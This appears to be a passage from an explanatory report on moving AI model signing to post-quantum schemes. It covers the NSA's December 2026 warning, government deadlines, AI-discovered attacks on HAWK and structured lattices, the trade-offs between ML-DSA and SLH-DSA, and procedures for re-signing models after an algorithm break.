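These forecasts would matter less if an ordinary computer could break today's keys. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA said it had learned from AI companies of new findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA gave this warning alongside its urgent appeal to operators of national security systems, and the appeal also covered firmware signatures.

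In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Eight companies then backed the government's call to move to NIST's post-quantum standards. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

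The two government messages are consistent, because an attack can be urgent for a few targets without threatening everyone. Mozilla is planning for such an attack. It says it hasn't been told what the discoveries are, but understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, and that the advance doesn't require a quantum computer. Its engineers assume that a well-resourced state might now be able to break such a system.

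By 4 December, neither the companies nor the government had disclosed which system was affected, how much easier the discoveries make an attack, or whether anyone could carry it out. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice results that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The official wouldn't name the companies involved. The NSA's accompanying guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken. It suggests larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade.

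Browser makers are moving away from P-256 in response. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys on that curve from 15 March 2027. Mozilla is making similar plans but has not set a date. Several cryptographers have named P-256 as the system that might be at risk. But CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, sees no sign that the browser makers believe anyone can break it in practice today.

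Chrome's change applies to websites, so it won't invalidate any signature on a model. Still, P-256 is the curve that Sigstore originally built into most of its code, and Intel's chips use it to sign their attestation reports. Even without knowing what the discoveries are, a model maker can get quantum-resistant timestamps for its existing signatures now, in case someone breaks its key earlier than expected, and add ML-DSA to new ones. For the classical half of a hybrid signature, it could choose the larger curve P-384, which Mozilla believes is not at immediate risk. Mozilla counts Curve25519, which Ed25519 uses, among the weaker curves it may replace.

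### Deadlines and whom they bind

Governments had set most of their deadlines before these warnings. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* and Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* report the main US and UK dates. CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's (2022) list of required algorithms for national security systems, which are networks that hold classified information or are critical to the military and intelligence agencies.

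| Rule or plan | Whom it addresses | Dates for signatures | Does it bind makers of AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14412 (June 2026) and budget-office memo M-26-15 | Federal agencies, for their most important and sensitive systems | 31 December 2031, a year after the date for agreeing encryption keys | Not directly; contracts may pass the requirement on |
| NIST's transition report (October 2026) | Users of NIST standards, mainly federal agencies | Discourages RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallows them after 2035 | Not unless a law or contract requires NIST standards |
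| CNSA 2.0 (2022) | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | New systems from 2027; only quantum-resistant signatures on software and firmware by 2030 | Only those that supply such systems |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Organisations in the UK, especially large ones | Plan by 2028, move high-priority systems by 2031, finish by 2035 | No; it is guidance |
| EU coordinated roadmap (2025) | Member states | Start by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and most others by 2035 | No; it is a recommendation |

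None of these requires a company to put a quantum-resistant signature on a model that anyone can download. The federal requirements don't apply to all businesses, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* says they do extend to many organisations that work with the government. If the US government ran the hospital, its contract with a model supplier might include the 2031 date, but a private hospital that downloads a free model has no such contract.

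As Campbell notes, CNSA 2.0 doesn't include SLH-DSA, so a maker that signs its models only with SLH-DSA would not meet the NSA's requirements for a national security system, even if it switched by the deadline.

NIST's 2035 date also leaves whoever checks old signatures, in this case the hospital, to choose a cut-off date for trusting them. MeriTalk explains that a disallowed algorithm can no longer be used to apply protection, which for signatures means it can't be used to make new ones.

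Some technology companies have chosen an earlier date than governments. Google and Cloudflare aim to finish their own transitions in 2029, and Google has said it will put authentication first, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). The hospital could sensibly adopt the same date and tell suppliers now that from 2029 it will reject any new model without a quantum-resistant signature, and keep older models only if they have a quantum-resistant timestamp. NIST says that past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the first standard to full use. At that pace, the change that began with the August 2024 standards would end between 2034 and 2044, which may well be too late.

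## Whether to rely on lattices or on hash functions

A maker that replaces its elliptic-curve signatures has to choose between schemes that depend on lattice problems, such as ML-DSA and the planned FN-DSA, and schemes that depend only on hash functions, such as SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS. In 2026, AI models found new attacks on two kinds of lattice problem. Neither attack breaks a standard, but both exploit the structure that makes lattice schemes efficient.

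### What structure adds to a lattice

An ML-DSA signer multiplies its secrets by a large grid of numbers. In an *unstructured* lattice scheme, every number in the grid is random. In a *structured* one, the grid consists of blocks, and the first row of each block determines the rest:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| −2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| −6 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | −6 | −2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. The four numbers in the first row therefore determine all sixteen. ML-DSA's blocks have 256 rows, a size called the *degree*, n. ML-DSA-44 has four blocks along each side, which is roughly the *rank*, k. Its 4,096 random numbers determine a grid of more than a million, and computers can multiply by such a grid much faster than by a random one.

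Structure also keeps the public key small. In the toy signature earlier, the challenge was one small number, which a forger could guess. ML-DSA's challenge has 256 digits, and because of the pattern, one set of secrets works for all of them. Without the pattern, the signer would need a separate set for each digit and would have to publish 256 versions of t. With ML-DSA-44's other settings unchanged, the public key would grow from 1.3 kB to about 330 kB. That would be a lot to send over each web connection, but negligible next to a 140 GB download.

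The pattern might also help an attacker, because every short vector in a structured lattice comes with a family of shifted copies. Until recently, this concern was mostly theoretical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the lattice as generic. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) criticised a defence of lattice schemes that included the claim that no known attack exploits structure of rank two or more at the sizes in use. That claim was still true in December, but only because it was limited to the sizes in use.

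### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a lattice-based candidate in NIST's competition for additional signatures. Its lattice is the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and its secret is a set of arrows that generate this grid, such as (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, which in this example are √5, √2 and about 18 degrees. To forge signatures, an attacker looks for whole-number arrows with the same lengths and angles. In HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, each arrow has 1,024 coordinates.

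More than one answer fits, because the grid has symmetries. Turning both arrows by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), which have the same lengths and the same angle between them. Earlier research had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry, called a *nontrivial automorphism*, could use it to attack the scheme. Nobody knew whether an attacker could efficiently find one for HAWK's lattice.

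In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected effort to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and demonstration code recovered such keys within hours. HAWK-256 is only a practice target (The Hacker News, 2026), and the two proposed versions remain impractical to attack. But the attack roughly halves their strength in bits, so HAWK would need keys twice as large, which removes much of its appeal. Its developer withdrew it the day after the announcement, so at most eight of the nine candidates mentioned earlier remain.

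The attack on HAWK doesn't work against ML-DSA and FN-DSA (Falcon) because they hide something different. HAWK's attacker knows the lattice and looks for the hidden position of the arrows, so a symmetry of the lattice is a direct clue. Against ML-DSA and FN-DSA, the attacker has to find unusually short vectors in a lattice that looks random. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green confirms that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, although Falcon and HAWK are related.

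Green is worried because the attack needed no new mathematics. Mythos applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. He expects AI to make more progress of this kind against public-key schemes, which need tidy mathematical objects, than against ciphers, which are deliberately designed to be messy. Anthropic's other results fit that expectation. The same research programme made an attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster, and improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. These are only a few targets, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how much effort went into each.

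### The four papers of 30 November 2026

Four months later, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main one presents a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of *Ring-LWE* (the learning with errors problem on a grid with one block) and *Module-LWE* (the same problem on a grid with several blocks). ML-DSA relies on Module-LWE. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also released a Lean version of the main claims.

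The best review so far is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks before publication. It gives the number of steps, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(p(k) · log n),

where p(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is *quasi-polynomial*, which is far slower growth than cryptographers had thought possible for an attack on these problems. Take p(k) = 1 and logarithms to base 2. Doubling the degree from 256 to 512 then raises the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas a cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

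The rank makes the attack slow in practice. If p(k) were k², for example, going from rank 1 to rank 4 would raise the number of operations at degree 256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰²⁴. The real formula also has large factors that this example leaves out. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-DSA-44. A computer that had performed 10²⁷ operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹⁴⁸. Older attacks on ML-DSA are also far from feasible, but they need vastly less computation than the new one.

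NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) puts the attack's requirement at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, probably an error for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* puts it at billions of reliable qubits. By either estimate, a machine that could run this attack would have broken elliptic curves long before, since Google's design for breaking them needs only about 2²⁶ of the most resource-intensive operations.

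ML-DSA's stronger versions keep the degree at 256 and add blocks, and the new algorithm does badly as blocks are added. FN-DSA's larger version instead keeps the rank at two and doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024. If someone made the attack practical, that version would therefore probably add less protection than its designers intended. CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs doesn't cover FN-DSA.

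Extra blocks do not guarantee security either. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of what would remain if a related quantum problem became easy, describes a known way to convert a problem with several blocks into one with a single block, though the conversion requires a much larger modulus and adds noise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first concluded that these problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later update, which says the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for higher ranks.

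The other three papers are more favorable to lattices. They study how solving one lattice problem would help to solve another, and how well existing techniques work, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. CIRG says they strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream schemes of either kind. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for unstructured schemes. A strong model's failure to find an attack is some evidence of security, but how much depends on how thorough the search was, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish that too.

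Unstructured lattices could still turn out to be vulnerable to quantum attack. Such an attack might prepare many quantum states that each hold a little information about the secret, then combine them. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (Boucher, Fouque and Shen, 2026) gives a quasi-polynomial method for combining such states in a closely related problem. The method doesn't break standard learning with errors, because the known way of preparing the states produces too few, and those are only approximate. Hash functions have no known connection to this line of attack.

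### What the reviewers advise

CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It recommends that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because waiting would leave them with schemes that a much smaller quantum computer can break. It advises those who use the NIST standards to choose the highest security level their application supports, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems in which they can quickly replace a scheme. CIRG also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones. In a footnote, it mentions separate new attacks for ordinary computers that take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices.

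Biometric Update reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre left its guidance and its 2035 deadline unchanged. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. Two days later, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027 because AI is speeding up research on attacks. Ryan, writing for Trail of Bits, advises users of lattice schemes to do nothing for now because a mistake during a hurried change is the greater risk.

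### Larger keys, mixed schemes or hashes alone

The NSA's CNSA 2.0 list allows only ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, for general-purpose signatures. It also allows LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. The larger size protects ML-DSA against gradual improvements in known attacks and against the November algorithm in its present form. It would not help much if someone found a way to exploit the structure of its lattices efficiently at every size.

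CIRG's advice to combine schemes covers that case, provided the two schemes don't fail together. ML-DSA and Ed25519, the hybrid described earlier, might well fail together, because a machine able to run any practical version of the November attack could presumably also forge Ed25519 signatures. Pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA avoids this problem. ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-128s signatures together take 12,483 bytes.

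The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake goes further and wants blockchains to skip lattice signatures. According to The Block, he said the papers vindicated the hash-only plans of Bitcoin and Ethereum, and invited other chains to adopt an optimised hash-based scheme called leanSPHINCS. He agrees that the attack is impractical, but points out that large constants have tended to shrink. Blockchains have more reason than most systems to be cautious, because a payment made with a forged signature is hard to reverse.

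Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, suggests accepting larger keys and using unstructured lattices instead. He recalls asking "Why dance on the ledge?" when NIST chose structured ones. A 330 kB public key would suit a model publisher, but none of NIST's signature standards uses an unstructured lattice, so for now the hospital can't ask for one.

For model releases, the case for hash-based signatures is stronger than any of these arguments about lattices. Every model signature already depends on the hash function used in the manifest. SLH-DSA can use the same family of hash functions, and then it adds almost no new assumptions that could fail, whereas ML-DSA also needs the lattice problem to stay hard.

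### Choosing a scheme for each kind of file

| What needs a signature | Sensible choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | SLH-DSA, with ML-DSA-87 added for customers who must follow the NSA's list | One signature of a few kilobytes per 140 GB, which may have to last for years |
| Dataset | SLH-DSA on the root of a Merkle tree | One signature covers all the records |
| Log entries and short-lived certificates | ML-DSA, or batches under one signature | The log stores billions of signatures |
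| Log checkpoints | ML-DSA on each, and SLH-DSA on one a day | Frequent signatures, but long-lived evidence |
| Federated learning messages | ML-DSA | Many signatures that matter only briefly |
| Attestation reports | ML-DSA | The chip signs often and can't keep an exact count |
| Chip firmware | LMS, or SLH-DSA where nobody can keep a reliable count | Nobody can replace the checking program later |

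In a public log, one SLH-DSA-128s public key and two signatures take 15,744 bytes per entry, or 15.7 TB for a billion entries, compared with 6.2 TB for ML-DSA-44. Web certificates have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that a fully post-quantum connection currently requires an exchange of about 15 kB. Cloudflare plans to reduce this with certificates that share one signature on a Merkle tree. Batching also saves space with SLH-DSA. One signature shared by the 295 certificates in Conner's batch would take up 27 bytes of log space per certificate.

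In federated learning, a signature adds little to the size of a large update, but the protocol also involves many short messages. If 1,000 clients must each check a signed key from every other client, each client downloads 7.8 MB of SLH-DSA-128s signatures or 2.4 MB of ML-DSA-44 signatures, and the server sends a thousand times as much in each round. Signing with SLH-DSA-128s also takes about a second on an ordinary processor, which could be a nuisance on a small device.

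### Where hashes can't take over

Homomorphic encryption has to preserve sums, but a good hash function destroys every such relationship, so the digests of 4 and 2 reveal nothing about the digest of 6. Hash functions therefore can't replace lattices in homomorphic encryption or in the encryption that hides updates in systems such as ACORN. According to The Block, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said after the November papers that systems for computing on encrypted data badly need an alternative mathematical basis, at least as a backup.

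The new algorithm might matter more for homomorphic encryption than for signatures. Homomorphic encryption often uses a single block with a degree in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the attack works best at low rank and high degree. CIRG's published estimate covers only ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing encryption keys, so the margin for homomorphic encryption would need a separate estimate. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted patient notes until the attack improves. A hospital that uses homomorphic encryption should use it only for data that will soon stop being sensitive, or look for a scheme on unstructured lattices and accept slower computation.

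Proofs of computation are in a better position because Sable and FlashProve already commit to their weights with hashes. Lattice-based proofs are most useful where the data is lattice-encrypted, such as when a client proves that it encrypted its update correctly. A false proof is also less damaging than a leaked patient record, since the hospital can demand a new proof that uses another method. However, some hash-based proofs use Poseidon, a newer hash function whose simpler algebraic structure makes proofs faster, so confidence in SHA-256 doesn't automatically extend to them.

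### Re-signing models after a break

Suppose that in 2031 someone publishes a practical attack on ML-DSA, and the maker of the hospital's model has 500 releases signed with it.

1. The maker stops using its ML-DSA key and announces a date after which nobody should trust new signatures made with it.
2. It finds the original manifest for each release, from an offline copy or from a log entry whose evidence the attack doesn't affect. If it took the files from the model hub without checking, it might put a valid new signature on a model that a forger had already replaced.
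3. It signs each manifest with SLH-DSA. The maker doesn't have to read the 140 GB again. At a second per signature, all 500 releases take less than ten minutes.
4. It uploads the new signature files next to the models. The hospital downloads a few kilobytes and compares the manifest with the weights it already has.
5. The hospital changes its settings to reject anything from this maker that has only an ML-DSA signature. Until it does, a forger can still use the broken key.

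The hard part is showing that the new SLH-DSA key belongs to the maker. The maker can't vouch for it with the ML-DSA key, because by then a forger could do the same. It should therefore publish an SLH-DSA public key years in advance and keep the private key offline. Better still, it can sign every release with both schemes from the start. Then steps 2 to 4 are unnecessary, and the hospital only has to change a setting.

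If ML-DSA is broken, old timestamps and log checkpoints that carry only ML-DSA signatures immediately stop being evidence. A daily SLH-DSA signature on the log's checkpoint avoids this.

A break in SHA-256 would mean far more work. If attackers could find only collisions, digests that an honest maker had already published would remain safe. If they could match an existing digest, the maker would have to rehash every model with a different function, from copies it knew to be genuine. This takes only a few minutes per model, but it is possible only if the maker has kept such copies.

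The maker can re-sign only its own files, so the hospital has to re-sign its fine-tuned model and training records itself. If a supplier has gone out of business, the hospital can only sign a statement that it has held these exact files since a certain date. The hospital needs a list of every key it trusts and every signature it relies on, which is why Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Biometric Update, recommends keeping an inventory. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that readiness depends on how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change. The hospital could test its readiness by re-signing one old model as a drill and checking whether all of its servers then reject the old signature.
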